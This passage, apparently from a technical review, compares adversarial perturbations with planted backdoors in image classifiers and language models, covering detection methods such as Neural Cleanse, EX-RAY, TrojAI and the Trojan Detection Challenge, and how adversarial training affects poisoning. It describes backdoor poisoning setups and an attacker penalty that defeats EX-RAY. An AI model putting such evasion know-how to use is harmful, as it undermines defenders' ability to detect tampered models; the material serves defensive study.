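| CIFAR-10, up to 8/255 per value | 98 | 7.59 | 7.92 (41 models) | 12.01 |
| CIFAR-10, total size up to 0.5 | 20 | 3.50 | 4.04 (9 models) | 7.71 |
| CIFAR-100, up to 8/255 per value | 38 | 17.47 | 13.96 (10 models) | 29.47 |
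| ImageNet, up to 4/255 per value | 30 | 8.52 | 8.52 (30 models) | 17.88 |

"Total size" means the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The last column partly reflects better architectures, so the matched comparisons are more informative about adversarial training. In those comparisons, the average loss of accuracy is between 3.5 and 17.5 points, or between 4.0 and 14.0 when the architectures match exactly. Requiring an exact match lowers the figure only for CIFAR-100 and slightly raises both figures for CIFAR-10.

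The higher figure for CIFAR-100 is probably wrong. For the most robust model on that dataset, Bunzel gives a clean accuracy of 75.13% and a loss of 20.21 points, which implies that the ordinary model scored 95.34%. That is the substitute architecture's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a much easier dataset. Another network from the same family scores 80.75% on CIFAR-100, which would make the loss about 5.6 points. The average of 13.96 points is safer because it uses only exact matches, not substitutes, although it covers only ten models.

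Even an exact match does not isolate the effect of adversarial training, because the ordinary models' scores come from different publications with different training recipes, and about a quarter of the robust models in the largest group used extra training data. A few robust models lost no accuracy. The best result for CIFAR-10 with the limit on total size was 0.40 points above its matched ordinary model, and the best for ImageNet was 0.39 points above its match.

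Newer robust models also have higher clean accuracy. On ImageNet, their average rose from 60.25% for models published in 2020 to 77.35% for those published in 2024, while the best ordinary model's accuracy rose only from 90.20% to 91.00%. This supports the view of Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues that the methods used to make models robust caused much of the loss in clean accuracy, though better architectures must account for some of the improvement. The collection contains no robust model published after 2024.

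### The clean accuracy cost of removing a backdoor

Defences against backdoors can also reduce clean accuracy, and estimates of the loss vary widely. *BackdoorBench* reports that most of the defences it tested weakened the backdoor without greatly reducing clean accuracy. This finding covers one type of network and four datasets of small images, with 5% of the training data poisoned.

Abad and colleagues found much larger losses, even when they applied defences to unattacked models. The table shows clean accuracy for three of the defences, averaged over the networks on which each was run. NAD and I-BAU repair a finished model using some clean examples, while Metasift tries to select a clean subset of the data before training. The first row is the average for the four unattacked networks.

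| Defence, with no backdoor present | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9% | 69.4% |
| NAD | 68.3% | 0.1% |
| I-BAU | 39.6% | 1.2% |
| Metasift | 12.6% | 70.9% |

NAD reduced the models' accuracy on ImageNet to 0.1%, which is no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. Metasift did no visible harm on ImageNet but ruined the models on CIFAR-100.

Abad and colleagues ran every defence with the default settings from its published code, and they acknowledge that this probably underestimates several of them. A developer who saw an accuracy of 0.1% would change the settings or give up on the defence. These figures therefore show how badly an untuned defence can fail, rather than how much accuracy must be lost to remove a backdoor. In VanillaBench, most of the robust models lost several points of accuracy even though their developers had every reason to choose settings that worked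 well.

Where a repair does work, it may be incomplete. With 1% of CIFAR-100 poisoned, NAD left an average clean accuracy of 64.5% and an attack success rate of 33.2%. To compare such results, *BackdoorBench* combines the two effects into a "defense effectiveness rate":

$$\text{DER} = \frac{\max(0,\,\text{fall in attack success rate}) - \max(0,\,\text{fall in clean accuracy}) + 1}{2}$$

A defence that does nothing scores 0.5, and one that removes a backdoor with a 100% attack success rate without lowering clean accuracy scores 1. The formula gives equal weight to a point of attack success and a point of clean accuracy, so it can score a destructive defence too highly. For example, a defence could reduce the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 from 100% to 0% by making the model useless, with clean accuracy falling from 93.65% to 10%. It would score 0.58, higher than a defence that does nothing.

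Many papers do not report enough to judge how an attack affects accuracy on clean inputs. In the review by Abad and colleagues, papers reported an attack success rate for about 65% of the defences from AI conferences and 80% of those from security conferences, but clean accuracy for only about 48% and 39%, respectively.

### Clean accuracy and accuracy under attack

The next table compares the attacks and adversarial training. The CIFAR-10 figures come from Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, who attacked their models with ten steps of projected gradient descent. The CIFAR-100 models are all ResNet-18 networks. Abad and colleagues trained the honest and backdoored ones, and Wang and Liu trained the adversarially trained one, which they tested with AutoAttack. A backdoored model's accuracy under attack can't exceed 100% minus the attack success rate, because any image that the trigger sends to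 the wrong class counts as an error.

| Dataset | Model | Attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Honest | None | 93.81% | not applicable |
| CIFAR-10 | Same honest model | Perturbation | 93.81% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarially trained | Perturbation | 83.51% | 43.51% |
| CIFAR-100 | Honest | None | 76.87% | not applicable |
| CIFAR-100 | Backdoored, patch as trigger | Trigger | 68.52% | at most 2.59% |
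| CIFAR-100 | Backdoored, universal perturbation as trigger | Trigger | 76.10% | at most 0.78% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarially trained | Perturbation | 56.56% | 25.02% |

A model can score well on clean inputs and still be vulnerable to adversarial perturbations or contain a backdoor, because the test includes almost none of the inputs on which it would fail. Nobody chose the test images to mislead this model, so accuracy on them does not measure how close they are to images it gets wrong. The test images also don't normally contain the backdoor's trigger. If one in 10,000 happened to contain it, those images would lower clean accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points, even if the backdoor always worked.

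Low accuracy on clean inputs is also hard to interpret, because it can come from a poorly made backdoor, an older architecture, a short training run or a defence. A buyer who required at least 65% accuracy from a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 would accept both backdoored models in the table and reject the adversarially trained one.

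## Whether a planted trigger can be told from a natural weakness in a finished model

A buyer can learn little about backdoors from clean accuracy, but can search the model for a pattern that makes it assign many images to one class. Finding such a pattern does not prove that somebody planted it, because Tao and colleagues found natural backdoors in all 56 of the normally trained models they examined.

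If backdoors and adversarial perturbations both exploit learned features, a planted trigger may look like any other strong feature, as Khaddaj and colleagues argue it does in training data. But if the main difference is that a backdoor attacker has altered the model, the alteration may have left traces. Proofs of undetectability show that some attackers can avoid leaving usable traces, but most published backdoors have no such guarantee.

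### Trigger inversion and Neural Cleanse

Trigger inversion means searching a finished model for a small pattern that sends many inputs to one class. The best-known method is Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019. The defender needs the weights and some clean images, but not the original training data.

The program takes each class $t$ in turn and looks for a pattern $p$ and a mask $m$. The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how much of the pattern replaces the image there:

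$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m \odot p$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. Where the mask is 1, the pattern covers the image completely, and where it is 0, the image stays as it was. The program then solves

$$\min_{m,\,p}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(f_w(x'_i),\,t) \;+\; \lambda \sum_j m_j$$

The first term is small when the model assigns the altered images to class $t$, and the second is small when the mask is small. The program adjusts $\lambda$ during the optimization so that the mask shrinks while the model still assigns nearly all the altered images to $t$.

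This gives one mask size $s_t = \sum_j m_j$ for each class. In a model with a patch backdoor, a small pattern should be enough to reach the target class, while the other classes should need larger ones. Neural Cleanse therefore looks for a class whose mask is unusually small compared with the rest:

$$\text{anomaly index} = \frac{|s_t - \text{median}(s)|}{1.4826 \times \text{median}_k\,|s_k - \text{median}(s)|}$$

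The constant makes the denominator match the standard deviation if the mask sizes follow a normal distribution. The program reports a backdoor if a class's mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

Suppose a model has ten classes with mask sizes of 12, 55, 57, 58, 60, 62, 65, 68, 70 and 75. The median is 61 and the median distance from it is 5, so the class with the mask of 12 has an index of $49/7.4 = 6.6$. If the smallest mask were 40 instead, perhaps because two classes look alike, its index would still be 2.8, and Neural Cleanse would report a backdoor in a model that may not have one.

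The objective does not refer to an attacker or to poisoned data. With the model's weights fixed, optimizing it amounts to Brown and colleagues' search for an adversarial patch, with an added penalty on the mask's size. It can also find universal perturbations, because a mask can be faint as well as small. On a 32-by-32-pixel image with values from 0 to 1, a mask of 0.04 everywhere changes no value by more than 0.04, which is about the limit Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used. The mask sums to about 41, the same as a solid patch of 41 pixels, so the penalty is the same for both.

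The search can also miss planted triggers. Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, tried to find and remove five kinds of backdoor from CIFAR-10 models with Neural Cleanse. It made no difference to the two backdoors whose triggers adapt to each image, and these still succeeded more than 99% of the time. It also failed against all five when the trigger made the model assign images from each class to the next class. In that case no single class attracts images from all the others, so there is no unusually small mask to find.

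### EX-RAY

In *EX-RAY*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) tried to sort the patterns that such a search finds into planted and natural ones. In one natural example, a patch of 25 by 25 pixels made an ImageNet model with no backdoor label 78% of hummingbird pictures as juncos, a kind of songbird. The patch looks something like a junco's eyes and beak.

The models came mainly from TrojAI, a US government research programme that challenged teams to tell clean models from backdoored ones. The second round used classifiers of artificial traffic signs, some of which looked very similar. In one clean model, two classes were both blue octagons with different small symbols in the middle. A search program called ABS produced a patch resembling one of the symbols, and both ABS and Neural Cleanse flagged the model as backdoored.

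Limiting the pattern's size doesn't solve this problem. The planted triggers in that round covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels. When Liu and colleagues set ABS to search for patterns of up to 3,200 pixels, it raised false alarms on more than 400 of the 552 clean models.

EX-RAY assumes that a natural trigger consists of features that distinguish the two classes anyway, while a planted one mostly adds something else. It makes the comparison at an inner layer of the network. Write $a(x)$ for the values at that layer and $h$ for the rest of the network, which turns them into a class. Given an image $x_V$ from the class under attack and an image $x_T$ from the target class, the program looks for the smallest mask $M$ over the internal units that meets two conditions:

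$$h\big((1-M)\odot a(x_V) + M\odot a(x_T)\big) = T$$

$$h\big((1-M)\odot a(x_T) + M\odot a(x_V)\big) = V$$

In words, exchanging the values of the selected units also exchanges the two answers. Both directions matter because a pattern can change the answer by hiding features of class $V$ as well as by adding features of class $T$. The program then proceeds as follows:

1. Compute a mask $M_1$ from clean images of the two classes. It shows which units distinguish them.
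2. Compute a mask $M_2$ from images of class $V$ with and without the pattern. It shows which units the pattern uses.
3. Call the pattern natural if the masks overlap enough, that is, if $\sum \min(M_1,M_2) > \beta \min(\sum M_1, \sum M_2)$ for a chosen threshold $\beta$.
4. If they don't, check whether each mask can do the other's job on more than 80% of the images. If so, call the pattern natural after all.

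The table shows results for the second-round models whose planted triggers were coloured polygons.

| Method | Backdoored models flagged (of 276) | Honest models flagged (of 552) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABS | 254 | 218 | 71.0% |
| ABS with EX-RAY | 198 | 19 | 88.3% |
| Neural Cleanse | 180 | 332 | 48.3% |
| Neural Cleanse with EX-RAY | 127 | 73 | 73.2% |

Neural Cleanse alone was less accurate than labeling every model clean, which would have been right 66.7% of the time. EX-RAY removed most of the false alarms, but it also labeled as clean 56 backdoored models that ABS had correctly flagged.

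Half or a third of the models in these tests had backdoors, presumably far more than in an ordinary collection. If 1 in 1,000 models on a download site had a backdoor, 100,000 models would include 100 backdoored ones. At the error rates of ABS with EX-RAY, a scan would flag about 72 of those and about 3,440 clean models, so only 2% of the flagged models would have backdoors.

Liu and colleagues also tuned the combined program on the public models and submitted it for testing on hidden ones. In three rounds, it scored a randomly chosen backdoored model above a randomly chosen clean one 89% to 90% of the time. ABS alone did so 55% to 82% of the time.

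EX-RAY tests whether a pattern looks like the difference between two classes. This is evidence of how the pattern arose but does not establish it, as two of EX-RAY's errors show. In one backdoored model, the planted trigger was a red polygon, and the two classes already differed in border color, red or white. EX-RAY classified the trigger as natural because it used a feature that separated the classes. In a model without a backdoor, where two classes were almost identical, the search found an arbitrary small pattern that resembled neither class, and EX-RAY classified it as planted.

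An attacker who knows the test can weaken the evidence. Liu and colleagues trained a backdoored CIFAR-10 model with an extra penalty that pushed its internal values for triggered images towards those for real images of the target class. With a strong penalty, EX-RAY could detect this model only by also flagging 65% of the models without backdoors. The model's accuracy on clean images was 82% with the strong penalty, down from 89% with a weak one, though a buyer might not notice the difference.

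They also found that the patterns were harder to remove from honest models. They retrained five honest and five backdoored CIFAR-10 models to ignore the patterns the search had found, then searched again. In the backdoored models, the average size of the smallest working pattern rose from 19 to 97, and clean accuracy fell by one percentage point. In the honest models, the size rose only from 25.8 to 60.2, and accuracy fell by 2.8 points. One would expect this if natural triggers rely on features the model needs for its ordinary work. Five models of each kind are only weak evidence, but a defender could test a model by retraining it this way and measuring how pattern size and accuracy change.

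### The drift of adversarial examples

Planting a backdoor may also change how a model responds to attacks that don't use the trigger. Mu and colleagues used 10,000 CIFAR-10 images to make untargeted adversarial examples, which succeed if the model gives any wrong answer. On a model without a backdoor, the wrong answers were spread about evenly over the classes. On models with a backdoor, at least 40% of the adversarial examples were classified as the backdoor's target class, whichever of the ten classes that was. An even spread over the nine wrong classes would be about 11% each.

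The search for these adversarial examples used no knowledge of the trigger, yet the examples resembled triggered images inside the network. Mu and colleagues compared the values at the last convolutional layer, just before the layer that chooses the class. For a backdoor triggered by slight warping, adversarial examples made on the backdoored model were an average distance of 15.85 from triggered images, compared with 48.13 for those made on a model without a backdoor. The gap was smallest for a trigger that adapts to each image, where the distances were 28.66 and 40.42.

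In *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024) report the same drift for German road signs and ten ImageNet classes. They suggest that planting a backdoor creates units that respond strongly to the trigger, and that a perturbation attack then tends to activate the same units.

Their proof concerns a linear classifier whose clean images leave some directions unused, like the corner pixel in the road-sign example. Let $P$ be the trigger, $\ell$ the number of poisoned images, $K$ the number of classes and $\tau$ the margin by which the model gets clean images right. If $r$ is the perturbation and $r_P$ its part along the trigger, then, for a suitable margin and size of perturbation,

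$$\frac{|r_P|}{|r|} \;\ge\; \frac{(\sqrt2-1)\,\ell|P|^2}{\sqrt{(\sqrt2-1)^2\ell^2|P|^4 + \big(\ell|P|^2 + \sqrt2K/(e^\tau+K)\big)^2}}$$

Niu and colleagues conclude that the perturbation is very similar to the trigger, but the bound guarantees only a weaker similarity. However many poisoned images there are, the guaranteed cosine similarity never exceeds 0.38, which allows an angle of 67.5 degrees between the perturbation and the trigger. This is still far above chance, since a random direction in a 32-by-32-pixel colour image would typically have a cosine similarity to the trigger of only about 0.02.

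The actual share can be much higher than the bound. In the backdoored road-sign classifier, the corner pixel has a weight of $-2$ and the other hundred pixels have weights of $\pm0.1$. A perturbation that follows the gradient has $2/\sqrt{2^2+100\times0.1^2} = 0.89$ of its length in the corner pixel. In the clean classifier, the corner weight is 0, so the perturbation doesn't change that pixel.

In deep networks, part of the resemblance between adversarial examples and triggered images has a simpler explanation. Any two images that a model assigns to the same class are likely to have similar internal values near the output. If many adversarial examples are classified as the target class, they will therefore show some similarity to triggered images even if they don't activate the backdoor. Checking whether the perturbation activates the backdoor requires looking at earlier layers.

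### What vision transformers add

In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (March 2026), Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues used ready-made backdoored transformers from the BackdoorBench collection. They knew the triggers, so they could compare the model's internal values for each clean image with those for its triggered version. Averaging the differences at every layer gave a "backdoor direction".

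The direction helps make the backdoor work. When the researchers removed it from the weights of 33 models, the average attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. Planting the trigger therefore left a definite trace in these models, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't compute the direction this way.

They then ran projected gradient descent on 3,200 clean images for each model, changing each colour value by at most 8/255. The table shows the share of adversarial examples that the model classified as the backdoor's target class when the attacker had poisoned 10% of the training data.

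| Trigger | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets: visible patch | 19.6% | 7.6% |
| TrojanNN: patch computed from a model | 17.8% | 0.7% |
| Blended: overlay on the whole image | 19.5% | 0.2% |
| SSBA: separate faint pattern for each image | 15.9% | 0.1% |
| WaNet: slight warping | 37.6% | 4.0% |
| BPP: slightly reduced colour detail | 20.5% | 41.5% |
| Even spread over all wrong classes | 11.1% | 1.0% |

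On CIFAR-10, the drift appears for every trigger, but it is weaker than the 40% that Mu and colleagues found in convolutional networks. On CIFAR-100, it nearly disappears for half of the triggers, whose target class attracts fewer adversarial examples than an even spread across classes would give. For the visible patch and the warping, the target class attracts well more than an even share, but Karayalçin and colleagues note that other classes attract similar shares. Only the reduced colour detail produces a drift that would clearly point a defender to the right class. Karayalçin and colleagues conclude that the pattern is largely confined to datasets with few classes. This fits the earlier evidence, since Niu and colleagues used only ten ImageNet classes.

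The comparison of internal values is also mixed. Karayalçin and colleagues measured how closely each perturbation's effect inside the network matched the backdoor direction, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. In the middle layers of the CIFAR-100 models, adversarial examples that reached the target class scored about 0.84 when the backdoor trigger was reduced colour detail and 0.72 when it was warping. When the trigger was a visible patch, they scored 0.08, the same as adversarial examples that went to other classes. Similarity for the patch rose only near the output, where any image assigned to the target class would be expected to move in that direction.

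A likely reason is that a faint perturbation can imitate a faint trigger but not a bright patch. The attack on clean images therefore found the backdoor when it could imitate the trigger, and otherwise used the model's natural weaknesses. When the researchers started from triggered images, the attack partly reversed the backdoor for every kind of trigger, and between 20% and 50% of the images mostly went back to their original class. However, this method requires already having a triggered image.

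They also wrote a program that looks for traces of a backdoor in the weights alone. It compares the direction the output layer uses to recognise each class with the weights of the first few layers, and flags a class that stands out. It needs no images and takes about a minute per model. It easily detected the warping and reduced-colour backdoors, gave borderline results for the separate faint patterns, and failed on patches. An attacker who controls the training could probably evade it.

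A strong drift of adversarial examples toward one class doesn't prove that someone planted a trigger. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that a universal perturbation caused GoogLeNet, which nobody had tampered with, to assign most images to a few dominant classes. A defender who sees such a drift would need to know how often it occurs in untampered models of the same kind.

### Planted and unplanted triggers in language models

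With a language model, the defender searches for a piece of text instead of a patch. The Trojan Detection Challenge, a 2023 competition, tested how well such searches recover planted triggers. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024) describe the results in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*.

The organisers fine-tuned Pythia language models with 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion weights to contain 1,000 backdoors each, with ten triggers for each of 100 target outputs. Entrants received the weights, all 100 outputs and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80. This is much more information than a defender normally has, since a buyer rarely knows which outputs an attacker wanted.

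The competition scored each entry in two ways. Recall measures how closely the submitted strings match the planted triggers. For a single target output, let $Q$ be the set of planted triggers and $S$ the set of submitted strings. Then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\sum_{q\in Q} b(q)}{|Q|}, \qquad b(q) = \max_{s\in S}\, \text{BLEU}(s,q)$$

BLEU, a score from machine translation research, measures how many short sequences of words two texts share. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. The formula takes the highest BLEU score for each planted trigger and averages these scores over the triggers.

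The other score, the reverse-engineered attack success rate, measures how closely the model's output for each submitted string matches the target output, again using BLEU. It doesn't compare the strings with the planted triggers, so an entrant can get full marks with strings that the organisers never planted.

Most entrants scored close to the maximum on attack success rate, and the winning team scored 0.987. The team used the model's gradients to propose replacements for each token of a candidate string, tested some of them and kept the best. Maloyan and colleagues report that even simple searches without gradients could find strings that worked.

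The winning team's recall was only 0.167. Sentences drawn at random from text resembling the known triggers would score between 0.14 and 0.17 through accidental overlaps. The entrants had found strings that reliably produced the target outputs, but the strings contained almost no information about the triggers the organisers had planted.

So the models responded to many more triggers than anyone had planted. A defender who finds a string that makes a model write a harmful command has shown that the model is vulnerable, but not that an attacker planted that string or anything like it. Removing the string may also leave a planted trigger in place.

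The planted triggers also didn't stand out as better than nearby strings. Maloyan and colleagues tried several objectives and found that a search starting from a planted trigger could often improve on it by changing some of its tokens. After the organisers tried to correct this before the final phase, improvements took longer to find, but the planted triggers still weren't consistently the best among nearby strings.

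One team did find a trace of the planting. Its search for a trigger for one output finished much faster when it started from the planted trigger for another, even when the two triggers and outputs were unrelated. The fine-tuning seems to have linked the planted triggers in some way. To use this, however, the team needed the examples the organisers had provided.

Another explanation for the low recall is that BLEU compares wording, so a string that activated the same internal rule in different words from the planted trigger would score badly. The entrants' strings and the planted triggers could therefore work by the same mechanism. But nobody could recover the wording of the triggers, which an investigator would need to search a training set or a log of past queries for signs of the attacker.

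### The TrojAI programme

The largest set of tests comes from TrojAI, which the US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) started in 2020 and extended in 2022. The final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), covers image classifiers, object detectors, language models, game-playing systems and cybersecurity models. In each detection round, teams submitted programs that had to judge whether finished models had backdoors without seeing the training data. The test sets for the first twelve rounds contained 1,730 models without backdoors, alongside the backdoored ones.

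Weight analysis and trigger inversion dominated the competition. Weight analysis looks for statistical irregularities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the defender has other models for comparison. Trigger inversion takes much more computing power, but Reese and colleagues describe it as arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew larger. Methods that worked in one domain often needed substantial changes to work in another.

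TrojAI ranked detectors by cross-entropy loss, which penalises confident mistakes most heavily. A detector that always gave a 50% chance of a backdoor would score 0.693, and the programme's target in the early rounds was half that. In the third round, ABS with EX-RAY scored 0.323. Reese and colleagues later combined five detectors from three teams and reached 0.149 on held-out models from the same round. That is equivalent to giving the correct answer a probability of 86% each time, compared with 72% for a loss of 0.323. Combining them evidently helped because detectors from different teams picked up different clues.

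A detector could score well on these models without being able to tell whether a trigger was planted. The organisers made both groups of models, so the detector might be recognising patterns left by their training process. They also did not select the models without planted triggers for having strong natural ones, so the detector might be measuring only how strong a trigger is.

Reese and colleagues investigated this by studying the honest models that detectors most often misjudged. They counted an honest model as a candidate for a natural vulnerability if the best submissions from at least half of the teams misjudged it. The first twelve rounds had 126 candidates, or 7% of the honest models, and the share was between 4% and 14% in most rounds.

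The second round had only two candidates among 72 honest models, although Liu and colleagues had estimated that up to 40% of the honest models in that round's public set had natural backdoors that were hard to tell from planted ones. A team's best program may have learned to ignore natural triggers that an ordinary search would report, so the low number of candidates does not mean that natural triggers were rare.

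The candidates tended to have undergone stronger adversarial training than other clean models. In the fourth round, the strength of that training was the only setting that clearly distinguished them. The link is surprising because, according to Liu and colleagues, IARPA had introduced adversarial training one round earlier to suppress natural triggers. In the fifth round, half of the 36 candidates were trained on the same dataset of grocery reviews, one of eleven in use. Either that dataset encourages natural weaknesses or the detectors performed poorly on unfamiliar data.

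None of these patterns held in every round, and many clean models with the same settings caused no trouble. Reese and colleagues say that further analysis is needed to establish whether the candidates had natural vulnerabilities. They prefer that term to "natural trojans" because "trojan" implies intent. But they acknowledge in their summary that such weaknesses blur the line between a flawed model and an attacked one.

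They are more pessimistic about large language models, where they call traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible. A trigger in such a model can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation, and there are far too many possible texts to search.

### Tests that could settle the question

A fairer test could start by searching a large collection of clean models for those with the smallest and most reliable natural triggers. The testers could then plant triggers of similar size and success rate in other models with the same architecture and training data. The detector would receive each model with a working trigger and classify the trigger as planted or natural. If it did well, it would have found a sign of the planting itself, but if it did no better than chance, its success on ordinary benchmarks would have come from measuring trigger strength.

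Some of the clean models should also have features that happen to resemble common triggers, such as small coloured squares on real signs. The planted triggers should include some that use existing differences between classes, like the red polygon that EX-RAY missed. The attackers should know how the detector works, because a trace they can remove with a small change to training is of limited use. The results should include the share of alarms that are false when a realistic proportion of models are backdoored, not only when half are.

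For language models, the organisers of a competition could run the same search on the original model before they plant anything. Strings that already produce the target output in that model are natural triggers. Strings that work only after the fine-tuning depend on it in some way, even if they look nothing like the planted ones. Maloyan and colleagues suggest comparing the original and fine-tuned models to isolate planted triggers, but they point out that a defender may not have the original. Someone who downloads a finished model can make the comparison only if the developer has also published the original.

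## Whether a defence against one attack protects against the other

Adversarial training teaches a model to give the same answer when someone alters its input. A backdoor trigger also alters the input, so adversarial training should protect against both attacks if triggers and perturbations are the same phenomenon. But if a backdoor is essentially the result of tampering with the training data, adversarial training may do nothing, because it starts from the same poisoned images and labels. It could even help the attacker, since a model trained to ignore faint patterns relies more on conspicuous ones, and many triggers are conspicuous.

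Experiments have found both protection and harm.

### Triggers that adversarial training strengthens

Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, trained pairs of networks on the same poisoned images, one in the ordinary way and one with adversarial training. The adversarial training used projected gradient descent, with changes limited to 0.3 per pixel on MNIST and 8/255 per colour value on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They used clean-label poisoning, adding a patch to the bottom-right corner of 5% of the training examples, all from the target class. The patch measured 3 by 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 21 by 21 on ImageNet.

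| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 17.2% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 98.8% | 93.4% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.0% | 0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 79.3% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 72.4% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 55.5% | 18.4% | 65.4% |

With ten classes of equal size, 5% of the training set is half of the target class. A single ImageNet class holds only about 0.1% of the images, so the 5% cannot be a share of the whole set there. The effect also appeared with less poison. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the success rate rose from 15.2% to 88.9%. The success rate rose from 31.1% to 69.8% for a one-pixel trigger, and from 31.4% to 95.1% for a patch in a randomly chosen corner.

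Weng and colleagues saw the same pattern with interval bound propagation, a training method that also proves a lower bound on robust accuracy. On MNIST, it raised the backdoor's success rate from 36.3% to 92.4%. One of their CIFAR-10 results fits the pattern less well. When they added layers meant to filter noise out of the network's internal values, without adversarial training, the backdoor's success rate rose from 64.1% to 99.6% even though robust accuracy stayed at 0%.

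Their explanation is that adversarial training makes fragile features useless, so the network turns to robust ones, and a patch that always appears with the same label is a robust feature. They support this with saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect the output. The adversarially trained network's maps followed the visible objects more closely. This evidence is suggestive, but it does not establish that the change in features caused the higher success rate.

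Adversarial training raised the success rate of one of their triggers on CIFAR-10 from 33.5% to 72.4%, even though Weng and colleagues call that trigger non-robust from a human perspective. The trigger removed the blue from a small region of the image. It looks like a counterexample, but it may be robust in the technical sense, because removing the blue can change a value by far more than 8/255, and an attacker limited to 8/255 often couldn't undo that.

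Adversarial training may also make a model rely more on a backdoor trigger. It perturbs every image at every step, including the poisoned ones, but a change of 8/255 cannot hide a bright patch. In Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack, the attacker perturbs the poisoned images to the same effect. The effect of adversarial training is an inference from how the two methods work, and Weng and colleagues did not measure it.

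The NeurIPS meta-review (2020), the conference's summary judgement of the paper, found the phenomenon interesting but questioned the framing. It suggested a narrower claim, that robust models rely on different features and therefore learn triggers more readily when the poisoned images match their labels. Unlike a general trade-off, which would make every backdoor stronger, this claim leaves open what happens when the poisoned images have false labels.

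### Triggers that adversarial training removes

Manoj and Blum tested poisoning with false labels, also on MNIST and with the same limit of 0.3 per pixel. Their trigger, a faint "X" in the top-left corner, stayed within that limit. After ordinary training with 5% of the data poisoned, it worked 100% of the time for every target digit. After adversarial training with the digit 0 as the target, it worked at most 5% of the time, even with 30% of the data poisoned. The highest success rate for any target digit after adversarial training was 6%, and the rate never exceeded 2% when 20% or less of the data was poisoned.

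The errors on the training set suggest how this happened. With 5%, 15%, 20% and 30% of the data poisoned, the adversarially trained network got 7%, 17%, 22% and 33% of its training examples wrong. Each figure is close to the poisoned share plus the 2% it got wrong without poisoning, so the network probably left most of the poisoned examples unlearned. The ordinary network got only about 1% wrong, so it must have learned nearly all of the poisoned examples.

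A simple geometric argument shows why. Let $x$ be a clean picture of a 7 and $x+p$ the same picture with the trigger $p$ and the false label 0. Adversarial training with a limit of $\varepsilon$ asks for the answer 7 everywhere within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, and for the answer 0 everywhere within $\varepsilon$ of $x+p$. The image halfway between them, $x+p/2$, falls under both demands if

$$\max_i |p_i| \le 2\varepsilon$$

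If the trigger is smaller than this bound, no model can satisfy both demands. Clean pictures outnumber poisoned ones, so ignoring the poison generally gives the lower loss. Manoj and Blum's trigger had a size of 0.3, well below the bound of 0.6. A patch that turns black pixels white changes them by 1, which is above the bound, so the demands don't conflict. If the poisoned pictures are correctly labelled, the demands don't conflict at any trigger size, because the clean and poisoned pictures belong to the same class.

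Manoj and Blum also prove that adversarial training can test the training data. If the developer can find the weights with the lowest worst-case loss, has enough data, and trains against a set of changes that includes the trigger, then either the loss is low and the model resists the trigger, or the loss is high and the developer can reject the data. In the experiment, the network's error on attacked training images rose from 9% without poison to 13% with 5% poison and 41% with 30%. At 5%, a developer would need a good idea of the normal error to notice the difference. Under similar assumptions, they prove that training a model to resist every permitted trigger is nearly equivalent to filtering enough poisoned examples out of the data.

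### The kind and size of the perturbation

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, varied both the perturbations used in training and the triggers. They began with a clean-label patch of 3 by 3 pixels in 0.5% of CIFAR-10. As they raised the training perturbation's limit per colour value from 4/255 to 12/255, the backdoor's success rate climbed to 100%, as Weng and colleagues would expect. At 16/255 the success rate fell to nearly zero, but clean accuracy was only about 70%.

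Gao and colleagues had more success with spatial adversarial training, in which the attack moves pixels slightly instead of changing their values. It reduced one patch's success rate from 100% to 3.0%, with a clean accuracy of 84.2%. They think this works because moving the pixels distorts the patch. Random movements gave weaker protection, leaving a success rate of 45.0% at about the same clean accuracy.

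For triggers spread over the whole image the results were reversed. Training with a limit of 4/255 per colour value reduced the success of a faint overlay of a cartoon cat from 98.5% to 4.6%, whereas spatial training left it at around 80%. A defender who doesn't know the trigger therefore can't choose the right kind of training in advance. Gao and colleagues combined the two kinds and tested the result on seven attacks:

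| Dataset | Training | Average clean accuracy | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 94.4% | 97.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Combined adversarial | 81.6% | 2.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 75.9% | 97.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Combined adversarial | 56.2% | 5.5% |

Gao and colleagues' figures don't show that one round of training protects well against both attacks. The combined training used a limit of only 2/255 per colour value, and they measured clean accuracy and backdoor success but not robust accuracy. They also designed an attack for an opponent who knows about the defence, and it succeeded less than 3% of the time against models trained with a limit of 8/255. This is weak evidence for the defence, because the same attack worked at most 48.7% of the time on ordinary models, and a plain patch could already defeat adversarial training of this type.

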